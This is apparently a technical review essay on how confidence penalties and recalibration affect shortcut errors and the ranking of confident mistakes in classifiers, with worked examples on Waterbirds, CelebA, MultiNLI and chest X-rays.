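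Adjusting the confidence score produced large gains for many of the 84 ImageNet classifiers tested. The largest EfficientNet-V2 could not reach a 2% error rate at any coverage with its ordinary confidence score, but with an adjusted score it reached that rate while answering 55.3% of the images. The gains also held when the test images differed from the training images.

A three-class example shows how the score can reorder predictions. One image has logits 3, 1 and −4, and another has 1.8, −0.9 and −0.9. Softmax gives both 88% confidence. With p = 2, the first gets a normalized score of 0.59 and the second 0.82, so the image with the larger top logit drops in the ranking.

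Xia and colleagues use this property to explain why normalization works. Label smoothing leaves wrong predictions with larger top logits than correct ones at the same softmax confidence, so normalization lowers the wrong ones' scores. In their experiments, normalization brought the smoothed networks close to the standard ones. It hardly changed the standard networks, whose top logits lack this extra information. Even after normalization, some large misclassified areas in the street scenes kept their high confidence.

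### The repair fails with two classes

With two classes, the normalized score is constant. If the logits differ by d, subtracting their average leaves d/2 for the predicted class and −d/2 for the other. The p-norm of this pair is

(2 · (d/2)^p)^(1/p) = 2^(1/p) · d/2

Dividing d/2 by this gives a score of 2^(−1/p), whatever the value of d. For p = 2, every image scores 0.71, whether the case is barely decided or nearly certain and whether the answer is correct or a shortcut error. The score therefore can't rank the images, and changing p changes only the constant.

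The repair therefore can't be used on Waterbirds, CelebA or CivilComments, though it could work on MultiNLI, which has three classes. Leaving out the subtraction doesn't solve the problem. The score then varies with the average of the two logits, but softmax ignores that average, so the loss doesn't directly train it to carry useful information. In Xia and colleagues' smoothed ResNet-50, the average logit was close to zero anyway. Cattelan and Silva advise going back to ordinary softmax confidence when normalization doesn't help, but on a two-class task that leaves any damage from the penalty unrepaired.

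### Does the damage occur with two classes?

Xia and colleagues ran three smaller two-class experiments. Two used tabular data, one to predict whether a bank's telephone marketing would succeed and the other to predict whether an online shopper would buy something. The third classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. In all three, label smoothing worsened the average error rate across coverage levels. On the film reviews, it did so despite lowering the error rate at full coverage, the same pattern as on ImageNet.

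The effect was weaker on the two tabular datasets, and those results are noisy because the networks made few errors. Xia and colleagues suggest that simple data are easier to fit evenly, which would leave less of an imbalance.

The experiments also used unusually strong smoothing, with α set to 0.6 instead of the usual 0.1. This makes the target for the correct class 70% instead of 95%. When the model is 90% confident in a wrong answer, α = 0.6 cuts the corrective push by a third, compared with about 6% for α = 0.1. The experiments show that label smoothing can damage the ranking in two-class tasks, but not how much damage the usual setting does. They also don't divide the test data into groups.

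A recent theoretical result suggests that the damage isn't inevitable. In *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) study two-class linear classifiers with a penalty on the logit, of which label smoothing is one case. They prove that if the data follow a normal distribution, the penalized loss is lowest when the signed logits, which are positive for correct predictions and negative for errors, have the smallest possible spread relative to their average. Under that assumption, a smaller relative spread means fewer errors and places the remaining errors closer to zero confidence compared with the correct answers. The penalty would then improve the ranking or leave it unchanged.

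Beck and colleagues also find that the strength of the penalty mostly changes the length of the classifier's weights and has little effect on their direction. Changing only the length multiplies every logit by the same number, as temperature scaling does. Going from weak to strong smoothing in this setting would therefore be close to uniform shrinkage. Xia and colleagues, by contrast, found that stronger smoothing made ranking in deep networks steadily worse.

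The assumption of a single normal distribution fits shortcut data poorly. On Waterbirds, the background raises the signed logits of the majority group and lowers those of the minority group, so they form two overlapping clusters. A confidence penalty can tighten the majority cluster while leaving the minority cluster where the model makes confident errors.

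## The view that the penalty must target groups or likely errors

On a fourth view, a penalty helps only if it lowers confidence where a shortcut is likely to mislead the model. Label smoothing, focal loss and the other general penalties apply the same rule to every image, so they can lower confidence on the majority group and still leave confident errors on the minority group.

Finding those cases takes extra information, which may be a description of the shortcut, a collection of known errors or a group label for each example. The methods differ mainly in how much of this information they require.

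### Softening the examples that a shortcut already solves

*Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) introduced a method that needs a description of the shortcut but no group labels. The main test used sentence pairs from MultiNLI. Besides negation words, this dataset has a shortcut based on word overlap. When two sentences share most of their words, the second usually follows from the first. This shortcut gives the wrong answer on pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".

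They first trained a small classifier on word overlap alone. For each training pair, β is the probability that this classifier gives to the true label, so β is high where the shortcut works. They also trained BERT in the ordinary way and softened its output probabilities p:

target_k = p_k^(1−β) / Σ_j p_j^(1−β)

Finally, they trained a second copy of BERT on these targets, a step called self-distillation. When β is zero, the target equals the first model's output, and as β approaches one, it approaches an even split over the classes. The formula is equivalent to temperature scaling in which each training example's logits are divided by its own temperature, 1/(1 − β).

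On Waterbirds, the method would give the four groups very different targets. Suppose β comes from a classifier given only the background, and the first network assigns the true label 99.9% probability on every training image.

| Training image | β | Target for the true label |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.984 | 53% |
| Waterbird on water | 0.852 | 74% |
| Landbird on water | 0.148 | 99.7% |
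| Waterbird on land | 0.016 | 99.9% |

Under these targets, a network gains little from the background and can match them only by using the bird's features. If it mistakes a new waterbird on land for a landbird on land, its confidence should be about 53%, far lower than under standard training. But correctly classified landbirds on land would get the same confidence, so the targets don't guarantee a useful ranking of errors. A reviewer who checks the least confident cases would mostly see ordinary landbirds.

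On HANS, a test set in which word overlap doesn't reveal the answer, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 69.1%. On ordinary MultiNLI pairs, accuracy stayed at 84.3% and ECE fell from 9.0 to 5.4 points. Self-distillation without the β-dependent softening reached 64.4% on HANS. About three of the eight points gained on HANS therefore came from soft targets that don't depend on the shortcut, and about five came from adding the β-dependent targeting.

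Utama and colleagues also looked at confidence on HANS pairs in which the second sentence repeats a run of words from the first but doesn't follow from it. Every error on these pairs is a shortcut error. Their histograms show lower confidence than in standard BERT, and the more confident answers were more likely to be correct. Uniform shrinkage could explain the lower confidence but not the better ordering. This is unusually direct evidence that a targeted penalty changes confidence where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. However, the histograms don't provide an AUROC. Accuracy on this sentence type, including pairs where the second sentence does follow, also rose from 52.7% to 66.5%, so the change in ranking is hard to separate from better predictions.

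The method did much worse at recognizing duplicate questions. On pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning, accuracy rose only from 9.8% to 19.8%, and accuracy on true duplicates in the ordinary data fell from 88.4% to 85.0%. Word overlap alone solves almost 80% of that training set, and β exceeds 0.8 for 53% of it, compared with 12% of MultiNLI. Most targets are therefore close to an even split, and the second network has little to learn from. Waterbirds looks more like the duplicate questions in this respect, because β exceeds 0.8 for both majority groups, which make up 95% of its training images. On the question task, adding 2,500 examples that break the shortcut raised the method's accuracy on the difficult pairs to 77.1%, compared with 71.6% for standard BERT with the same additions.

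### Penalizing confidence on known errors

Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, don't require anyone to describe the shortcut. They need labeled validation data on which the model makes the kind of mistake it will make later. They train a network normally, sort the validation images into those it gets right and those it gets wrong, and then continue training with the loss

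cross-entropy(training images and correct validation images) + λ · C(misclassified validation images)

where C is the average of −(1/K) Σ log p_k over the misclassified images. With two classes, C is lowest at 50% confidence. They set λ to 0.5 in most experiments.

The penalty has a drawback for rare groups because it does not use the true labels of the misclassified images. Suppose the network classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird with 90% confidence. Cross-entropy on the true label would push the "landbird" logit down with strength 0.90. The penalty pushes the confidence only toward 50%, with strength 0.40, and the weight λ halves this to 0.20. Training with the penalty therefore lowers the network's confidence on such images but does little to help classify them correctly.

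For Waterbirds, Choi and colleagues trained the first network on half of the usual training set and used the other half for validation. That half contains only about 28 waterbirds on land. They tested on data with the same group proportions as the training set and on the usual test set, half of which is minority images. The "fine-tuning" rows are the important comparison because they use the same validation images with their true labels and no confidence penalty. All figures are percentages except ECE, which is in percentage points.

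| Test data | Method | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, most confident 90% | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training proportions | Standard | 96.8 | 99.1 | 3.4 |
| Training proportions | Fine-tuning | 96.9 | 99.4 | 1.1 |
| Training proportions | Confidence minimization | 96.8 | 99.2 | 1.8 |
| Half minority | Standard | 84.3 | 88.2 | 15.1 |
| Half minority | Fine-tuning | 85.9 | 89.0 | 15.3 |
| Half minority | Confidence minimization | 86.5 | 89.5 | 13.9 |

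When the test data matched the validation data, fine-tuning was slightly better. When they differed, confidence minimization had the highest accuracy and the lowest ECE, but the improvement over fine-tuning was small, and its ECE of 13.9 points was still poor.

The gain also seems to come more from higher accuracy than from better ranking of images by confidence. By these figures, a reviewer who checked the least confident tenth of the half-minority test set would catch 30% to 32% of all errors under each of the three methods. Self-adaptive training, a rival abstention method, could answer 70.0% of the images at 95% accuracy, compared with 66.5% for confidence minimization. Choi and colleagues don't report the results by group, so the model's confidence on the remaining shortcut errors is unknown.

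The method helped more with other kinds of shift. On images of lymph-node tissue from hospitals that were absent from training, ECE was 11.5 points, against 23.6 for fine-tuning. A reviewer who checked the least confident tenth of predictions would catch about 26% of the errors instead of 19%. One possible reason is that the Waterbirds validation half contains few minority images to learn from.

Choi and colleagues also compared their method, confidence minimization, with label smoothing, which is untargeted, on satellite images. On images from later years than the training data, the area under the accuracy-coverage curve was 74.5 for standard training, 74.3 for label smoothing with α = 0.25, 76.4 for confidence minimization and 76.2 for fine-tuning on the same validation data. Nearly all of confidence minimization's advantage over label smoothing could therefore come from the additional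 labeled data rather than from targeting.

### Why standard training calibrates each group to its own disease rate

Group labels allow a more precise correction. In Kina and Petersen's chest X-ray study, a chest drain is the shortcut for detecting a collapsed lung. Three quarters of the sick patients in the training data had a drain, and three quarters of the healthy patients didn't. If sick and healthy patients were equally common, the disease rate would be 75% among patients with a drain and 25% among the others.

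Suppose the network can detect a drain and so can add a constant c to the "sick" logit of every patient who has one. The slope of that group's average cross-entropy with respect to c is the group's mean predicted risk minus its disease rate. Training lowers the loss until the slope is zero, where the mean prediction equals the disease rate. The same happens in the group without drains. The network is then calibrated on the training data because it treats a drain as evidence of disease, and a general confidence penalty doesn't remove that evidence.

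Kina and Petersen propose two corrections. The first adds a penalty during training:

loss = cross-entropy + (λ/2) · [σ(mean risk of sick patients) + σ(mean risk of healthy patients)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the mean risk across the groups with and without a drain. The penalty is zero when the two groups have the same mean risk among sick patients and the same mean risk among healthy patients. It needs group labels in training but not for new patients. Unlike a confidence penalty, it can raise confidence as well as lower it.

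A small training batch may lack some combinations of disease and drain, which makes the averages unreliable. In a second version of the penalty, Kina and Petersen therefore store the predictions for the whole training set and compute the averages from those.

The other correction leaves the trained model alone and adjusts its predictions. If r is the predicted risk and π is the disease rate in the patient's group, the risk for a common disease rate of 50% has the odds

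r / (1 − r) × (1 − π) / π

Suppose a healthy patient with a drain has a predicted risk of 60%, and a sick patient without one has 40%. If the disease rate is 75% among patients with a drain and 25% among those without, the adjusted risks are 33% and 67%, so the sick patient now ranks higher. Label smoothing with α = 0.1 would at best turn the original 60% and 40% into 59% and 41%, leaving the order unchanged. The adjustment can reverse the order because it uses a different function for each group. Within a group it only rescales the risks, so it can't separate two patients with a drain any better than the original model.

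Kina and Petersen fitted a flexible calibration curve for each group on validation data, weighted so that sick and healthy patients counted equally. On CheXpert, this correction gave an AUROC of 0.73 both where drains are a misleading sign of disease and where they are a helpful one. That was a large gain in the first case and a large loss in the second. A hospital where drains still correlate with the disease would therefore lose accuracy by using the correction.

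They also trained classifiers on top of two medical image models, whose weights they left unchanged. The table gives AUROC with the penalty computed from the stored averages.

| Image model | Method | Sick with drain against healthy without | Sick without drain against healthy with |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedImageInsight | Standard | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| MedImageInsight | Training penalty | 0.77 | 0.89 |
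| MedImageInsight | Recalibration | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| MedSigLIP | Standard | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| MedSigLIP | Training penalty | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| MedSigLIP | Recalibration | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Both corrections seem to have gone too far here. If the drain no longer affected the scores, the two columns should be about equal, but the second is now clearly higher, as if a drain counted as evidence against the disease.

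Chance may explain part of this, because each dataset's test split has only 100 images. With about 25 images for each combination of disease and drain, an AUROC of 0.73 has a standard error of roughly 0.07 from the choice of patients alone. The drain labels are also uncertain. For CheXpert, they came from another classifier with an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 images, although Kina and Petersen kept only its most confident predictions.

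Recalibration also requires knowing which patients have a drain. This is realistic for a visible device in a hospital, but much less so for a subtle feature of an image's background.

### Separate thresholds for prediction sets

The prediction sets described earlier leave the model's probabilities unchanged and indicate uncertainty by including more than one label. They are produced by conformal prediction, which gives each candidate label a score. In the simplest version, the score is one minus the label's probability. The method then uses held-out data to set a threshold so that 90% of the true labels score below it. For a new image, it returns every label that scores below the threshold.

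A single threshold can fail a small group without missing the overall target. If a group makes up 2.5% of the data and its sets contain the true label only 51% of the time, the other groups need just 91% for the total to reach 90%. Octadion and colleagues found almost this pattern in the Waterbirds experiment described earlier, which used CLIP. A separate threshold for each group raised worst-group coverage there from 51% to 85%. (Most of the remaining shortfall is a result of reporting the lowest of four noisy group estimates.)

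The system can use these thresholds without the bird's true label. For an image on land, it compares the "landbird" probability with the threshold for landbirds on land, and the "waterbird" probability with the threshold for waterbirds on land. Since the model often gives waterbirds on land a low "waterbird" probability, their threshold is low. Suppose it is 10%. An image on land with 88% for "landbird" and 12% for "waterbird" then gets both labels, so the user knows the prediction is uncertain.

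But this doesn't change the model's own confidence. The model still assigns the image an 88% probability of "landbird", whether the bird is a landbird or a waterbird, and both birds get the same two-label set. In the CLIP experiment, the average set grew from 0.98 to 1.21 labels overall and from 1.08 to 1.28 for the worst group, so at least 28% of that group's sets contained both labels. The guarantee for each group would hold even if the model's scores were useless, since the system could reach 90% by returning both labels most of the time.

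Octadion and colleagues tested five ways of training the final layer and found that the choice changed worst-group coverage by up to 36 points with a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with separate thresholds. Good coverage with separate thresholds is therefore poor evidence that training has fixed the confidence scores. Wider prediction sets may not help people, either. Octadion and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people used prediction sets to make decisions, and equalizing coverage between groups produced the largest disparity in outcomes of any rule tested.

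### The objection that no one can target an unknown shortcut

All these methods depend on someone having found the problem, or at least having data that contain it. Utama and colleagues list automatic discovery of shortcuts as an open challenge. Choi and colleagues note that their guarantees apply only to inputs that the penalized data represent. Octadion and colleagues cite a known mathematical result that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee exact coverage for every possible combination of input features from a finite sample. A developer has to choose which groups to protect and may not think of the right ones.

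One reply is that not every image needs a group label. Octadion and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the background, or the gender label in CelebA, from the image features. When they assigned groups from these predictions, worst-group coverage stayed within two points of its value with true groups in 30 of 34 combinations of model, dataset and training method. New images then need no labels, but someone still has to identify the shortcut and label the training set. Octadion and colleagues also advise against inferring a protected attribute such as gender when this would affect decisions about individuals.

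Another reply is to learn from errors, as Choi and colleagues do, without asking what caused them. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, add an estimate of uncertainty to this approach. Their network outputs an amount of evidence e_k for each class, which is never negative. The probability of a class and the overall uncertainty u are

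p_k = (e_k + 1) / S and u = K / S, where S = Σ (e_k + 1)

With no evidence for either of two classes, both probabilities are 50% and the uncertainty u is 1. With evidence of 18 for one class and none for the other, the probability of the first class is 95% and u is 0.1. A penalty during training discourages evidence for any class, so the network should be confident only when the training data support it. Ye and colleagues then retrain the last layer on held-out data, with weights that depend on u. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 92.2% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 84.4% on CelebA, without group labels.

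These gains may come more from the held-out data than from the uncertainty estimate. Ye and colleagues describe the weights as emphasizing misclassified examples, but their formula gives weight 1 to a correct example and weight u to a wrong one, and u cannot exceed 1. A wrong answer with 95% confidence would get a weight of at most 0.1, so the most confident shortcut errors would count least. The Waterbirds validation set also spreads each kind of bird evenly over the two backgrounds, so sampling the classes equally, as Ye and colleagues do, nearly balances the groups. The CelebA result is better evidence, because only 182 of its 19,867 validation images show blond men. Ye and colleagues do not report, for either dataset, how confident the retrained model is in its remaining errors.

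*Improving Group Robustness under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) challenges this view by using a general confidence penalty to find the minority. The method trains a first network with the entropy penalty and selects the training examples with the highest prediction entropy. It then trains a second network on the data with extra copies of those examples. If the network's predictions on minority images have noticeably lower confidence, the method can find those images without anyone knowing what the shortcut is.

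The first network must not memorize its minority examples, or they would look as easy as the rest. Oh and colleagues therefore replace cross-entropy with the loss 2 − 2p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the labeled class. With two classes, the slope of this loss with respect to the logit gap has size 2p(1 − p). When p is 2%, the slope is 0.04, compared with 0.98 under cross-entropy, so training hardly corrects a confident mistake. This loss also keeps the network from fitting wrong labels, which was the main purpose of the study.

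In a small two-dimensional example, the network without the entropy penalty was confident about the minority points, so the selection missed them. With the penalty, the selection found most of them, so a general penalty did lower confidence selectively in this example. On Waterbirds with 30% of the labels flipped, minority images made up to 30% of the selected examples, compared with 5% of the data. The comparison network for that experiment lacked both the entropy penalty and the special loss, so the result doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. The examples selected are also training images, and the second network, which makes the final predictions, has no confidence penalty.

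Selecting low-confidence examples finds the minority group only if the first network is already less confident on that group. Jones and colleagues found the opposite among the blond men in CelebA, where standard networks were more likely to be wrong when they were more confident. Unless the penalty first changes this pattern, selecting uncertain examples would miss the errors it is meant to find.

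## Whether the penalty changes what the model learns from minority examples

A confidence penalty can correct shortcut errors only if it changes how much a network relies on the shortcut. Otherwise, it can at most rescale or reorder the network's confidence scores. Theorists have reached opposite conclusions about this. One analysis proves that label smoothing and mixup can make a model use the background and ignore the object, while two others prove that mixup helps a network learn features that standard training misses. The analyses make different assumptions about the training data, including whether the shortcut has any exceptions. In practice, a shortcut usually has a few exceptions, which a large network can memorize.

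### Why label smoothing and mixup favor the steadiest feature

Chidambaram and Ge (2024) study a two-class linear classifier in *For Better or For Worse?*. They divide the input into a low-variance feature and a high-variance feature. The low-variance feature could be a background that looks the same in every photograph of a class, and the high-variance feature could be the object, which varies in shape and pose.

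Let m be the logit gap in favor of the true class on one training image. Under label smoothing with α = 0.1, the loss is lowest at m = 2.94, or 95% confidence, and rises on either side, so the average loss is lowest when m is 2.94 on every image. A feature that is constant within each class can give every image exactly this m, but a feature that varies within a class makes m vary too.

Suppose the background signal is 0.1 on every image, the bird signal ranges from 1 to 3, and both favor the true class. A weight of 29.4 on the background and zero on the bird gives every image a gap of 2.94. Any weight on the bird makes the gaps vary between images and raises the loss, even though the bird separates the two classes more widely.

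Chidambaram and Ge prove that the weight on the high-variance feature shrinks to zero as the variance of the low-variance feature goes to zero. They assume that the low-variance feature has a different mean in each class and that the high-variance feature varies within each class. The result holds for any α between 0 and 1. They prove the same for mixup with any symmetric distribution of mixing shares, as long as some mixing occurs.

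Weight decay can favor the bird over the background because it penalizes the square of each weight. To give every image a gap of at least 2.94, the classifier needs a weight of 29.4 if it uses the background but only 2.94 if it uses the bird, so the penalty is 100 times as large for the background. Chidambaram and Ge prove that, for cross-entropy with weight decay, at least half of the squared length of the weight vector goes to the high-variance feature. Their proof requires the stronger assumption that the high-variance feature can separate nearly every example by more than the low-variance one can.

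For general networks, they prove the weaker result that the label-smoothing loss exceeds its minimum by at least a constant times the variance of the predicted probabilities within each class. Training therefore pushes the network to give all images of a class the same output, but the result doesn't establish which features the network will use to do so.

### Experiments with a shortcut that is always right

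Chidambaram and Ge tested the theory on two pairs of classes, airplanes against automobiles from CIFAR-10 and apples against aquarium fish from CIFAR-100. In every training image, they replaced the red value of the top-left pixel with 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. They left the test images unchanged. They then trained logistic regression for 100 passes through the data, with 20 evenly spaced settings for each method and five runs per setting. Weight decay ranged from 0 to 0.1, label smoothing from 0 to 0.75, and mixup's α from 0 to 8.

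Test error was high at every setting of label smoothing and mixup, and much lower at every nonzero setting of weight decay. As expected, the trained weights showed that the models with label smoothing or mixup erred because they relied almost entirely on the altered pixel.

The ranges for label smoothing and mixup include zero, which is plain cross-entropy without weight decay, and the error was high at zero too. So the experiment shows that these methods fail to remove a shortcut that weight decay removes, but not that they make a model rely on the shortcut more than plain cross-entropy does.

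The second experiment used handwritten digits on faint colored backgrounds, with one color for each digit. Chidambaram and Ge assigned the colors to different digits in the test set, so that the background matched the wrong digit. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units over the same ranges of settings, again with five runs each. Test error was again high for label smoothing and mixup at every setting, and much lower with any weight decay.

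Weight decay succeeded here only because the backgrounds were faint. Chidambaram and Ge limited the color values to 16 on a scale that normally runs to 255. They note that weight decay needs this limit to succeed, while the other two methods fail even without it. The backgrounds in Waterbirds are ordinary photographs that fill most of the image, so weight decay has no comparable advantage there.

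Chidambaram and Ge report error rates but not confidence, though their theory implies that confidence on new images could be extreme. With α = 0.1, a classifier that uses only the altered pixel needs a weight of 29.4 to reach its 95% target. If that pixel is one standard deviation from the mean in an unaltered test image, its value is about 1 or −1, so the logit gap is about 29 and the confidence is nearly 100%. Label smoothing limits confidence on the training images, but that limit needn't hold when the pixel's value is outside its training range.

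Both experiments used shortcuts that had no exceptions in training. Every airplane had the same altered pixel value and every digit had its assigned color, so the training data contained no minority examples. A model could not have learned from this data that the shortcut was unreliable. Waterbirds does contain minority images, which make the background a less reliable predictor of the label.

### Why exceptions can reverse the result

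The core feature can be the steadier one when the shortcut fails on some training examples. In the linear problem of Puli and colleagues, the shortcut fails on about 10% of them, so the model must ignore it to produce equal gaps across examples. Here, the preference for steadier features that Chidambaram and Ge describe favors the core feature.

Standard training also behaves differently in the two problems. After a linear model has fitted all its training data, cross-entropy moves it toward the max-margin solution, which gives every example a gap of at least some fixed size with the smallest possible weights. Keeping the weights small favors features with large values, which are the object in Chidambaram and Ge's setting and the shortcut in Puli and colleagues' setting. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature if the shortcut's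 scale is large enough, fewer than a tenth of the examples are exceptions, and the inputs have enough noise dimensions. The model then fits the training exceptions using the noise, and its accuracy on new exceptions is no better than 50%.

On Waterbirds, neither feature is perfectly steady. The background points to the true class on 95% of the training images and to the wrong one on 5%. If we code these as 1 and −1, the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.44. Suppose the bird signal has a mean of 1, a standard deviation of s, and varies independently of the background. Near its minimum, the label-smoothing loss is roughly proportional to the squared distance from the target gap. Each feature's best contribution to the average gap is then proportional to

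(mean / standard deviation)²

which is 4.3 for the background and 1/s² for the bird. For s = 0.5, the bird's value is 4, so the background supplies slightly more than half of the average gap, and the average waterbird on land falls just on the wrong side of the boundary. For s = 0.25, the bird's value is 16. The background's share drops to 21%, and the average waterbird on land is on the correct side.

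By this estimate, label smoothing can help or fail on the same dataset, depending on how cleanly the network's features already separate the two kinds of bird. The estimate assumes a linear classifier on fixed features, so it doesn't cover cases where the penalty also changes the features.

### How mixup can help a network learn rare features

Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, study a small convolutional network whose features do change during training. Each input consists of several patches, one of which contains a feature of the true class. This feature is usually a common one and occasionally a rare one, and they give the example of cows, most of which are brown and a few black. The other patches contain random noise, and some also contain a weak trace of a common feature from either class.

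One proof shows that standard training learns the common features first. Examples with rare features still have a high loss, which the network can reduce by learning the rare feature or by memorizing each example's noise, whichever is faster. In the proof, the share of the n training examples with the rare feature is proportional to n^(−3/4), and so is the rate at which the network learns that feature. It memorizes noise at a rate proportional to n^(−1/2). For 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, these rates are 0.001 for the rare feature and 0.01 for the noise. The network therefore fits the rare training examples without learning their feature, and it misclassifies about half of new examples that have it.

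Mixup uses common features to help the network learn rare ones. When it blends an image of a brown cow with one of a black cow, a single patch can contain parts of both. The network already responds to the brown part, so the update for that patch also strengthens its response to the black part. In the proof, the network then learns the rare feature strongly enough for the test error to fall almost to zero.

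Zou and colleagues trained a network with and without mixup on 300 synthetic examples, 10% of which had rare features. The network learned the rare features much better with mixup. When they switched mixup off halfway through training, the network kept what it had learned about them.

They also switched mixup off early on CIFAR-10. The loss on the training images then fell almost to zero, so the network became highly confident on them, but test accuracy did not fall. For a ResNet-18 trained without other augmentation, stopping mixup after 125 of 200 passes gave substantially higher test accuracy than using it throughout. Mixup's effect on features can therefore persist after it stops limiting confidence, so an accuracy gain from mixup isn't evidence that low confidence in the finished model caused the gain.

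The theory leaves out the main difficulty of shortcut data, which is that the misleading feature is strong. In the proof, the strength of the misleading traces is proportional to 1/n, so they are extremely faint in a large dataset. But a waterbird on land has a land background as vivid as any landbird's. Some blends weaken that background as a cue. When mixup blends 70% of a waterbird on land with 30% of a landbird on land, the background is entirely land, but the target is 70% "waterbird". About 10% of random pairs in Waterbirds include at least one minority image, twice the minority's share of the data.

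### When mixup learns two features and when it learns one

In *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup*, Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2022) consider classes with two features each, either of which is enough to identify the class. They use midpoint mixup, which always blends two examples equally. In the simplest version of their data, one feature has a strength between 0.1 and 0.9, and the two features' strengths add up to one.

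Midpoint mixup learns both features because their strengths have the same sum in every image. Suppose the strengths are 0.2 and 0.8 in one image and 0.7 and 0.3 in another. A model that uses only the first feature outputs 0.2 and 0.7, while a model that uses both equally outputs 1 each time. Midpoint mixup favors the constant output. It also keeps a substantial gradient on the weaker feature, whereas under cross-entropy that gradient can fade once the model can classify the example using the stronger feature. With a large number of classes, a two-layer network provably learns exactly one feature for nearly every class under standard training, but both features for every class under midpoint mixup.

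They tested this by adding channels to each training image and filling them with a picture from another class. Each true class was always paired with the same other class, so the added picture was a perfect shortcut. The stronger the true image was, the weaker they made the added one. They left the added channels blank in the test images. The table gives the test error in percent, averaged over five runs of a ResNet-18. "Uniform mixup" draws every mixing share with equal probability.

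| Dataset | Standard training | Midpoint mixup | Uniform mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 16.6 | 14.8 | 9.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.8 | 22.3 | 18.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.3 | 53.6 | 53.4 |

Mixup clearly helped the networks learn the true image here, even though the shortcut had no exceptions in training. But the test images left the shortcut out instead of pairing it with the wrong class. A network that has learned both the bird and the background can classify a bird without a background, but it can still make a shortcut error when the two disagree. If it weights them equally, a waterbird on land gives it equal evidence for both classes.

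Chidambaram and Ge argue that their result is compatible with both earlier ones. In each case, the trained model uses signals that are steady within a class, and the results differ only in their assumptions about which signals are steady.

| Analysis | Steady within a class | Varies within a class | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chidambaram and Ge, label smoothing and mixup | Background | Object | Background only |
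| Puli and colleagues, equal gaps | Core feature | Shortcut, which is right 90% of the time | Core feature only |
| Chidambaram and colleagues, midpoint mixup | Sum of two features | Each feature separately | Both features |
| Zou and colleagues, mixup | Common and rare features | Noise | Common and rare features |

### How networks fit minority examples without learning from them

These analyses mostly treat minority examples as evidence against the shortcut, but a network can memorize them instead. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this matters in a linear model. Each input has a core feature, an easily learned shortcut that is right 90% of the time and, optionally, random noise unique to the example.

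Without the noise, the model first learned the shortcut under standard training, then switched to the core feature because the shortcut failed on the exceptions. The final model also classified new exceptions correctly. When the noise was present, the model used it to fit the exceptions, so it no longer needed the core feature to fit them. Bayat and colleagues prove that, for a large dataset with enough noise dimensions and a strong enough shortcut, the model fits all its training data but follows the shortcut on practically every new example.

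They also looked for memorization on Waterbirds by estimating self-influence, which is how much the probability of an image's true label would drop if that image were missing from the training data. Under standard training, self-influence was higher for minority images, such as waterbirds on land, so the network's confidence in their correct labels depends more on having seen those exact images.

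In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) looked for memorization inside a ResNet-50 by zeroing the weights of the few channels with the largest gradients for each group. Removing up to three channels changed training accuracy by up to 12 percentage points in the minority groups, compared with about 2 points in the majority groups. Test accuracy on the minority groups stayed fairly stable, which suggests that those channels mainly stored details of the training images.

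Their network had memorized only some of its minority training images, however. Its accuracy on landbirds on water was 48% in training and 36% in testing, and its accuracy on waterbirds on land was 70% in training and 57% in testing. More than half of its errors on new minority images would therefore have occurred even if it had been as accurate on them as on the minority images it was trained on. Sagawa and colleagues' networks had fitted all of their minority training images, so how much memorization contributes to the errors depends on the training settings.

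*FairDropout* (2025) provides more direct evidence that memorization does harm. For each minority training image, it identified the neurons whose removal most easily changed the prediction. Dropping those neurons improved worst-group accuracy on test data in about 75% of cases.

### What each penalty does to a memorized example

Before any memorization, the network gives each class a probability of about 50%. Memorizing a waterbird on land then raises the probability of "waterbird" for that image, say to 99%. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the logit gap toward the true class at these two probabilities. A negative value means training lowers confidence in the true class.

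| Loss, two classes | True class at 50% | True class at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.45 | −0.04 |
| Entropy penalty, β = 1 | 0.50 | −0.035 |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 0.19 | 0.00000004 |

At the start of training, all images have the same probability, so each loss weights minority and majority images equally and leaves the balance between the groups unchanged. The model usually learns the shortcut soon afterward. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* proves that an idealized network learns the shortcut early. If the majority share is 95%, the shortcut dominates early training unless the core feature is at least 90% as strong. When the shortcut dominates, the expected gap is negative for every minority example, however clear its core feature. In a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, the logits from the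 background alone also settled much sooner than those from the bird alone.

Focal loss gives extra weight to minority images only until the network has memorized them. Once the network assigns 99% probability to an image's correct label, the gradient from focal loss is about four millionths of the gradient from cross-entropy. Whether focal loss helps therefore depends on whether the network first learns to recognize the bird or memorizes the details of the individual image.

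Extra weight on rare examples can encourage memorization. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) gave the rarer class more weight in the loss, or sampled it more often, so that both classes counted equally. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed during long training runs. They attribute this to overfitting the minority group within the rarer class, such as blond men in CelebA, which rebalancing samples or weights far more heavily. Stopping at the right time seemed to prevent the collapse. Focal loss may do less damage because it reduces an example's weight as the fit improves, whereas the class weights in this study stayed fixed throughout training.

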